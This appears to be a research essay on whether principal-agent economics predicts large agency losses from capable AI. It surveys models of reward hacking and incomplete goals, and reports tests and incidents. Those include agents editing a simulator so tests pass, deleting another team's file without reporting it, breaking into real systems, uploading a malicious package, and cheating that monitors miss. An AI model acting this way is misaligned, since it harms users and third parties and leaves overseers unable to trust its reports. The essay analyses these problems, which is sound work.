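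The result depends almost entirely on the assumption that the principal is unaware. Carlier and Davidson found the same in one of the few existing models of unawareness, in which a worker can improve short-run results at the employer's later expense. They therefore doubted that anyone would learn much about accidents from new models of this kind. People disagree about whether designers will overlook a catastrophic action, and a modeller has to assume an answer. The AI scientist Yann LeCun, for example, thinks that simple terms in an AI's objective can easily rule out harmful actions. If he built a superintelligent system on this principle, nobody could use an agency model to check whether he had missed any. Modellers would also have to guess what actions a superintelligent system could take.

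Hanson was not convinced, and argued in the comments that ordinary agency relations must contain plenty of unawareness too. If models without it failed to explain a large share of real agency problems, economists would have good reason to add it. So people who worry about accidents must either claim that unawareness of AI is very different from the ordinary kind, or accept that modelling it would be a contribution. If they accept that, he thought, they have a mild burden to produce the models.

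One of the review's authors answered that the economists they had consulted did not expect to learn much from such models, though others might have disagreed. Hanson replied that the conclusions of the supply and demand model also follow quite directly, yet that model is still useful. The author agreed that the accident scenario involves unawareness on a very different scale from ordinary cases, and that this counts against the scenario. But a sudden and massive gap in intelligence would fairly naturally lead to such unawareness.

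Hanson has a point about simple models. Suppose the principal suspects that the agent can fake success but doesn't know how. If she offers the bonus, she nets 60 if her suspicion is wrong and −222.5 if it is right. If she doesn't offer it, she gets a safe 40. The bonus is worth offering only if the chance that she is right is below about 7%. If 180 of the 200 in damage falls on other people, she would accept a chance of almost 20%. Carlier and Davidson mention a similar case in a footnote, where competition, perhaps in wartime, leads principals to take risks that leave humanity worse off. They thought public economics was better suited to studying it. The calculation shows how much the principal's suspicion should matter, but it does not help her estimate the chance that she is right, which is what the disagreement with LeCun is about.

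### Are the models too brittle?

Carlier and Davidson also thought that principal-agent models are brittle, meaning that small changes in the assumptions can greatly change the conclusions. The textbook *Contract Theory* reports very few general results about what the best contract looks like. In the worked example, merely allowing fines removes the rent. So there is no general answer to how large AI rents will be, and it should not be very surprising if models of other situations don't include the outcomes AI researchers fear.

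Hanson replied that there are thousands of critiques of economics like this one, and that any area of theory can be called "brittle" and "limited". Another commenter answered that these complaints don't apply equally to every field, since physics is good enough to send a probe to a distant planet. Carlier and Davidson said they had not meant that economic theory was useless, only that existing models describe different situations and that we can't learn from a model about things it leaves out.

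Hanson seems right that brittleness alone is a weak reason to set a literature aside. Every model simplifies, and a result that appears in many different models can be informative even if each model is fragile. Carlier and Davidson make a stronger case when they identify a specific omission that matters to the scenario, as they do with unawareness.

Hanson also objected to the review's claim that he considered the literature strong evidence against very high rents. He had said only that people who think AI is radically different from the cases economists study should bear the burden of argument. The correction is fair, and it makes his position easier to defend. Showing that the literature is weak evidence therefore does not fully answer him, because he can still ask for a positive reason to expect unusually severe agency problems.

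Carlier and Davidson also warn that rents are too narrow a measure of what could go wrong, and that a bad outcome need not involve high rents. In the faking example, the agent gains 20.5, while the principal ends up 292.5 below the 70 she could have had with visible effort. But Carlier and Davidson do not always keep to this distinction. They call rents a measure of the principal's cost and infer that the accident scenario implies extremely high rents, when it implies only an extremely high agency loss.

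### Agents who do not work for wages

Most of the models assume that agents work because someone pays them, whereas an AI will probably work by default. Carlier and Davidson did not think this mattered much, because one could replace the wage with something else the AI cares about. For instance, an AI needs computing power to run, so its rent could be extra computing power for its own purposes.

Some later writers see a bigger difference. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) argues that incentive pay "has no purchase" on an artificial agent because it has no interests of its own. On this view, agency problems remain because the principal cannot specify her objective completely and the agent acts on information she never sees. Hadfield and Koh (2025), in *An Economy of AI Agents*, note that most humans dislike work, whereas developers could in principle design an AI's rewards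 to prevent shirking. In the worked example, the agent would then give up nothing by working, and the rent would disappear. But Hadfield and Koh also stress that developers cannot be sure what their systems are optimising. If an AI has some other use for its computing power, it gives up the gains from that use when it works, and the rent returns.

Incentives other than money are possible too. *Incentive-Responsive Agents* (2026) models how an AI agent responds to the prospect of keeping its position, without claiming that the agent wants this in the human sense. The experiment with real language models covered only 60 tasks and two models.

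Economists also study delegation without payment, where the principal restricts what the agent may do. For an AI this amounts to boxing, which means confining the system to certain actions. Carlier and Davidson did not expect this research to help, because it assumes that the restrictions hold, and the difficult question is whether they would.

### Later models of AI rents

In 2020, Carlier and Davidson knew of no work on how much rent AI agents could extract. Fudenberg and Liang (2025) wrote in *Friend or Foe* that economic theory had "only recently started" to study misaligned AI. In their model, a designer decides which facts about patients to show an AI that may be trying to cause harm. Suppose 25% of patients need treatment and the AI sees only an attribute that separates 1% of them from the rest. It can then cause at most 1% to be treated wrongly. Restricting what the AI sees limits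 the harm it can do, but nobody pays the AI in this model and it earns no rent.

Some newer contract models are about the people and companies behind the AI. In Sreenivas and Larson (2026), *Contracting for LLM Delegation*, the agent is whoever chooses a language model and decides how much text it may generate. *Adaptive Contracts for Cost-Effective AI Delegation* (2026) considers rents that go to the company providing the AI. The provider generally gains less as the principal tests its output more thoroughly, but it can gain more if testing makes an expensive model worth buying.

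Other models do treat the AI itself as the agent. Bergemann, Koh and Morris (2026), in *Mechanism Design for Alignment and Control*, study agents whose preferences and abilities the designer does not know. They note that an AI's rewards need not cost money, so a large reward for the AI is not automatically a loss for the human. *Contracting with an Agent under Model Mismatch* (2026) gives the principal an accurate model of the world and the agent a mistaken one, which is roughly the reverse of the accident scenario.

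*AI Misalignment and the Limits of Market Discipline* (Pinter, 2026) is probably the closest to what Carlier and Davidson had in mind. In the paper, firms give computing capacity to AI agents, which can divert some of it to an unauthorised task. The agents value their firm's profit but also a score from the unauthorised task, such as passing a test without solving the problem. The diverted capacity resembles the rent in computing power that Carlier and Davidson had suggested.

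Market prices restrain the agents to some extent. If they all divert more, firms want fewer workers and wages fall. Cheaper labour and scarcer computing power make the remaining useful capacity more valuable, which gives the agents more reason to use it productively. But diversion also raises the risk of a disaster that destroys part of everyone's output. That risk lowers the profit the agents can expect but not their scores, which makes diversion more attractive. With one set of numbers, Pinter finds that the economy can settle with the agents diverting either about 3% or about 87% of capacity.

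In this model, if every firm spends more on checking its agents, wages rise and useful work becomes less profitable, which partly offsets the benefit of better monitoring. Pinter also asked leading language models for plausible values, and their central answers imply little diversion "for now". This is a weak basis for an estimate, as Pinter acknowledges by calling the exercise exploratory.

The model does not show how rich AIs might become, because in it humans receive all the wages and profits, and the agents use the diverted capacity to raise their scores instead of saving it. Christiano's scenario depends on AIs accumulating what they earn, and none of these models estimates how much they would accumulate.

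## Whether a more capable agent costs its principal more

Christiano's story of lost influence works with rents of ordinary size, but the accident scenario needs an enormous loss on the delegated task itself. Alignment researchers mostly expect such a loss because the AI would be far more capable than the people it works for. Hanson doubts that a gap in capability makes agency problems much worse, and he, Christiano and Shah argued about this in the comments under *Agency Failure AI Apocalypse?*

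### Intelligence and information

Christiano thought most economists would treat a more intelligent agent as one with more information. They often do this already, since the principal in a model may lack facts that a real one could in theory work out. He added that the standard models also make the principal infinitely smart, so the modest rents in them arise between equally intelligent parties. He expected that if economists limited the reasoning of both sides, they would find costs similar to those of unequal information.

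Hanson replied that only particular kinds of information cause agency failures, such as information about the agent's ability and effort. He saw no obvious reason why smarter agents would have much more of this information, and in human experience smarter agents did not seem to be worse agents. He also said that some models already pair a perfectly rational agent with a principal of bounded rationality, who has a limited ability to work out the consequences of what they know. These models show no huge added rents. He argued that anyone who thinks relative intelligence creates large agency problems should offer a concrete model.

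Hanson is right that most of what a clever agent knows is harmless. A surgeon's knowledge of anatomy, for example, is the reason to hire her. But a gap in skill can also prevent a principal from judging an agent's effort, even when he can watch the agent work. Someone who barely knows the rules of chess could hire a grandmaster to play for him, watch every move, and still be unable to tell a careful move from a lazy one, though a stronger player could. In this case the gap produces the kind of hidden information Hanson considers troublesome, so I think Christiano has the stronger argument on this point.

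The losses need not be ruinous. In the earlier example of a project worth 100, the principal nets 70 if she can see the agent's effort and 40 if she pays nothing and lets it idle. However well the agent learns to disguise idleness, she can still get 40 by paying nothing, so she never loses more than 30.

Shah objected that standard models guarantee such a floor by assumption, because a rational principal cedes control only if she expects to do at least as well as by keeping it. Such a model can't represent an AI that leaves people worse off than if they had never used it, however capable the AI is. Shah thought the natural way to model AI was to make the principal less rational than the agent. In the example, the floor of 40 holds only because the principal knows that idling is the worst the agent can do. If the agent can also fake success and she doesn't know it can, she ends up with −222.5.

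A less rational principal would not necessarily do badly, though. She might be too cautious, refuse to delegate anything she can't check, and lose only the benefits of delegating. A capable agent can ruin her only if she trusts it too much.

### The missing models

The models Hanson mentioned could have settled much of this question. In November 2019, readers discussing his AI Impacts interview asked him which models he meant. One reader found the reported conclusion very counterintuitive and suspected that the models relied on assumptions that would not apply to humans and advanced AI.

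Hanson answered with a link to a Google Scholar search for "principal agent". The questioner had already run searches and looked through the five review papers cited in Hanson's post, without success. Hanson then added "bounded rationality" to the search terms and linked three papers. The questioner reported that each limited the rationality of either the agent alone or both sides equally, so none had a principal less rational than its agent.

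Another commenter had also searched for a reference and found none, and doubted that any would be convincing in the extreme case of a superintelligent system that wants only to make paperclips. The claim that agency problems get little worse with a smarter agent sounded to this commenter like a claim that such a system would leave most of what people value intact. The commenter agreed that the scenario was not very likely, but used it to make the disagreement clear.

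Someone who had also struggled to find relevant papers replied with some that partly fit. One was about delegation under limited awareness, which is relevant if knowing more facts counts as being more capable. In others, the principal and agent start with different beliefs, but the agent typically has the false ones.

Carlier and Davidson report in *What can the principal-agent literature tell us about AI risk?* that they found only two papers in which the principal's rationality is more limited than the agent's. They name one, *Moral Hazard With Unawareness*, in which either side can be the limited one. Yamashita told them that economists could certainly model a principal with limited rationality but mostly had not, because of the questions they were asking. For example, when economists study how firms exploit their customers' mistakes, the firm is the principal and the customer is the agent,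 so it makes sense to limit the agent's rationality.

This removes much of the support for Hanson's claim, because he could not point to a group of models in which weak principals do fine against brilliant agents, and two papers are too few to establish a pattern. But the scarcity of such models is not evidence that weak principals do badly, since economists mostly did not study the question. The people searching were also not specialists in contract theory, so they may have missed a model that Hanson had seen. His remark about human experience and his demand for a concrete model are unaffected.

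### An incomplete goal

*Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, 2019) had already laid some groundwork for such a model. It compares an AI's reward function, the rule that scores its behaviour, to a contract that does not cover every circumstance. Like people who draft contracts, designers leave things out because they can't think of everything and because writing down what they do think of takes effort.

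Economists had already studied agents with several tasks, some easier to measure than others. Strong incentives on the measurable tasks can make the agent neglect the rest, so the principal may do better with weaker incentives. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield apply this to AI systems that pursue their stated reward at the expense of what people want. They also consider more powerful systems that might rewrite their own reward, alter their hardware or manipulate people. Someone who wanted to correct the goal of such a system might have to buy it out, just as one party to a contract may have to pay the other to renegotiate. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield call these lessons speculative and do not calculate how the principal's losses grow with the agent's capability.

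*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) presents a mathematical model in which a person cares about several attributes of the world but gives a robot a goal that includes only some of them. Resources are limited, so beyond some point the robot can raise one attribute only by lowering another.

Their example is a system that recommends content. Its designers care equally about advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, the diversity of content and the well-being of the community, but tell the system to maximise only revenue and engagement. The squares of the four values can add up to at most 100. Suppose the system starts with low revenue and engagement, and that no value can fall below zero:

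| Stage | Revenue | Engagement | Diversity | Well-being | Total value to designers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 3 | 3 | 6 | 6 | 18 |
| Some optimisation | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 20 |
| Full optimisation | 7.1 | 7.1 | 0 | 0 | 14.1 |

The designers gain at first, because revenue and engagement were too low. But the system keeps optimising until it has taken everything from the two attributes nobody told it about. The designers would have been better off with a system too weak to get past the middle row. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell vary how far the optimisation has gone rather than how capable the robot is, though a more capable robot would presumably get further.

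The damage in the table is limited because the values cannot fall below zero. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove a more drastic result for cases where any sufficiently large change to the world is either impossible or undesirable, and where an attribute missing from the goal can fall low enough. In these cases, optimising a fixed, incomplete goal eventually pushes the person's utility below any given level, whichever attributes the goal includes and whatever method the robot uses.

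This result depends on the goal being fixed. If people can update the goal, they can tell the robot at each stage to work on whatever currently matters most. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show that this guarantees improvement, up to a point, if the robot does not waste resources and changes the world slowly compared with the time people take to react. The robot must also not stop people from changing the goal. Hanson could fairly say that firms already deal this way with managers who game their targets. But a more capable robot can act faster and is better able to interfere, so these conditions are harder to meet when the gap is large.

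### Too much competence

Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, come closer to what Hanson asked for, because in their model the agent's competence creates the danger. A designer conveys limited information about what she wants, and the agent gets a fixed goal based on that information. The agent then learns how its environment works and chooses the plan that scores best. The goal rewards outcomes regardless of how the agent brings them about.

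Marklund and colleagues compare the result with two extremes. A robot controlled by an untrained network will probably fall over and lie there, which is useless but harmless. A superintelligent robot pursuing a randomly generated goal might rearrange the whole world for a purpose nobody cares about. They call a result catastrophic if it falls below a safety threshold somewhere between the two.

One example from Marklund and colleagues is a coding agent that maintains the software for an energy grid. Its reward depends on keeping outages low and passing simulated safety tests. Most outages are protective shutdowns, so the agent loosens the limits that trigger them, then edits the simulator so that the software still passes. This creates a serious risk of a catastrophic blackout. The designer could have ruled out this trick if she had thought of it, but they argue that there are too many possible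 tricks to list in advance.

Their main theorem gives a minimum for the information the designer has to convey to get a safe result:

information ≥ *D* / *a*

Here *a* is the chance that a capable agent could bring about a given outcome if it tried, averaged over the environments it might face, for whichever outcome is easiest to reach. *D* measures how far the safety threshold lies above what an arbitrary goal would achieve. If the threshold is *v* and the arbitrary goal achieves about *m*, then

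*D* = *v* log₂(*v*/*m*) + (1 − *v*) log₂((1 − *v*)/(1 − *m*)).

The agent often can't reach the safe outcome the designer describes, so she has to describe many alternatives. Dividing by *a* increases the requirement to account for this.

With *v* = 0.5 and *m* = 0.01, *D* is about 2.3 bits. If *a* is one in a million, the designer must convey at least 2.3 million bits, or roughly 290 kilobytes. That is about the size of a small photograph, which is hardly an obstacle. Marklund and colleagues expect the real requirement to be vastly larger, because describing one safe outcome for the coding agent might take terabytes, and the designer might need millions or billions of such descriptions. They may be right, and the theorem gives only a minimum. But the conclusion that safe goals are impractical depends on these informal estimates as well as the proof.

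The theorem also assumes that learning how good one outcome is reveals nothing about any other. Marklund and colleagues relax this assumption by sorting outcomes into groups, so that the agent generalises perfectly within a group but not between groups. They argue that this would not help much. I expect systems trained on huge amounts of human writing to generalise more broadly than that, which would make the designer's job easier. Marklund and colleagues also acknowledge that developers usually stop training a system before they deploy it, and that such a system may not be maximising any goal when people use it.

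A more encouraging result, called Goldilocks' Law, is that under a mild condition, however little information the designer conveys, some goal and some degree of restraint on the agent will leave her better off than an agent that knows nothing would. So a somewhat capable agent can help its principal even though an extremely capable one with an equally crude goal would ruin her. This could reconcile Hanson's experience that people prefer smart butlers and drivers with the fear of superintelligence. Unfortunately, the theorem doesn't identify the point where help turns into harm.

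Nobody pays the agent in this model, so the model covers agency losses but not rents. It also leaves out the designer's choice of whether to use the agent. A designer who understood the danger could restrain the agent or leave it switched off, so, as Shah argued, ruin requires a principal who misjudges what she is delegating.

### When a misaligned agent is still worth using

A principal who judges well may gain from a capable agent even if its interests differ from hers. Herrmann, Qian and colleagues (2025) point out in *A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment* that people hire financial advisers whose fees they would rather not pay. The paper examines when the agent's better knowledge, and its access to options the principal lacks, outweigh the difference in values.

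In one example, a principal thinks there is a 50% chance of rain and may be offered a bet that pays 1 if it rains. Her agent always favors the correct outcome but is underconfident, giving rain a 60% chance when it is going to rain and 40% when it isn't. If the bet costs 0.50, she expects to gain nothing by deciding for herself. The agent would take the bet only when it is going to rain, so she expects to gain 0.25 by delegating. Even if the agent kept 0.20 from every winning bet, she would still expect to gain 0.15.

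A principal may have good reason not to let a more capable agent decide everything. Herrmann and colleagues prove that a principal who is willing to delegate every possible decision must, once she knows the agent's beliefs and values, agree with its preferences. This requires almost perfect alignment in practice. A more capable agent also faces different decisions than the principal would have faced. It may be able to manipulate people or enter high-stakes automated negotiations, so she could be worse off delegating even to an agent whose judgement she trusts.

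This supports Hanson on limited tasks and his critics on handing over control generally. But it applies only to a principal who can weigh all these factors correctly. Herrmann and colleagues assume that both sides are ideally rational, but admit this rarely holds in practice, particularly for AI systems built on neural networks.

### What AI agents have done

In Phelps and Ranson's 2023 shopping experiment, GPT-3.5 responded in a more nuanced way when the experimenters changed how much each party knew, while GPT-4, the stronger model, stuck more rigidly to its earlier alignment. These models are now very old, and the difference between them does not clearly favor either side of the debate.

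Alexander Pan and colleagues, whom Kolt quotes, compared agents of different ability in 2022. They found that more capable agents often exploited flaws in their reward, and so scored higher than less capable agents on the stated goal but lower on the true goal. This is the pattern in the recommendation example, and it is probably the most direct experimental evidence against Hanson on this question. But the researchers studied rewards they knew were flawed, so the result doesn't show how often a more capable agent leaves its principal worse off in ordinary use.

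Tests of recent commercial models show no such clear pattern. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) defines cheating as taking a forbidden or out-of-scope action to achieve a goal. Every model AISI tested on cybersecurity tasks tried this at least sometimes, and the models often failed to admit it afterwards, according to Axios' *AI's alarming new skill* (2026). The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* gives rates of 14.1% for GPT-5.4, 11.4% for its successor GPT-5.5 and 12.6% for GPT-5.6 Sol, with 475 runs each. Differences this small could easily be due to chance.

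Even if more capable models cheat at the same rate, the harm could grow. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* warns that such models could find unforeseen ways to cheat or put more effort into hiding their cheating.

The security company Gray Swan found much larger differences between models with its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which measures how often agents cheat to complete ordinary tasks, averaged over 25 scenarios. In one scenario, an agent asked to free up storage space deleted a large file that another team was using and did not report it. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8%. Google's newer Gemini 4 Neon cheated in 8.0%.

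These results count against any simple rule that more capable models cheat more. They don't show that capability makes a model more trustworthy, because the companies also trained these models differently. Even two models from the same company can differ in both capability and training. To isolate the effect of a capability gap, researchers would have to vary the agent's ability while keeping its goal, its training against cheating and its overseers' ability the same.

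Four incidents that Anthropic assessed in September 2026 illustrate how much training can matter. Its Claude models had broken into real systems during cybersecurity tests. Their instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected them to the internet. Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository, and in later re-runs it backed down only when it had unambiguous evidence that it was on the real internet. A research model of roughly equal capability stopped its attack once it realised that its target was real, but it continued in most re-runs, so its stopping may have been luck.

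Anthropic then recreated parts of the incidents in simulation. In one test, Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for the newer Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1. Anthropic suspects changes in training explain much of the improvement. The newer models took harmful actions only after stating, correctly, that the environment was simulated, so they might behave differently on real systems.

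All of these comparisons include only detected failures. Anthropic's first search, covering about 141,000 transcripts, missed one of the four incidents. One set of monitors, which read the models' reasoning, would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because that reasoning led them to classify the environment as simulated. Better concealment can make a model look safer than it is. If a weak model cheats in 10% of runs and its overseers catch nine cases out of ten, they record a rate of 9%. If a stronger model cheats just as often but they catch only half the cases, they record a rate of 5%.
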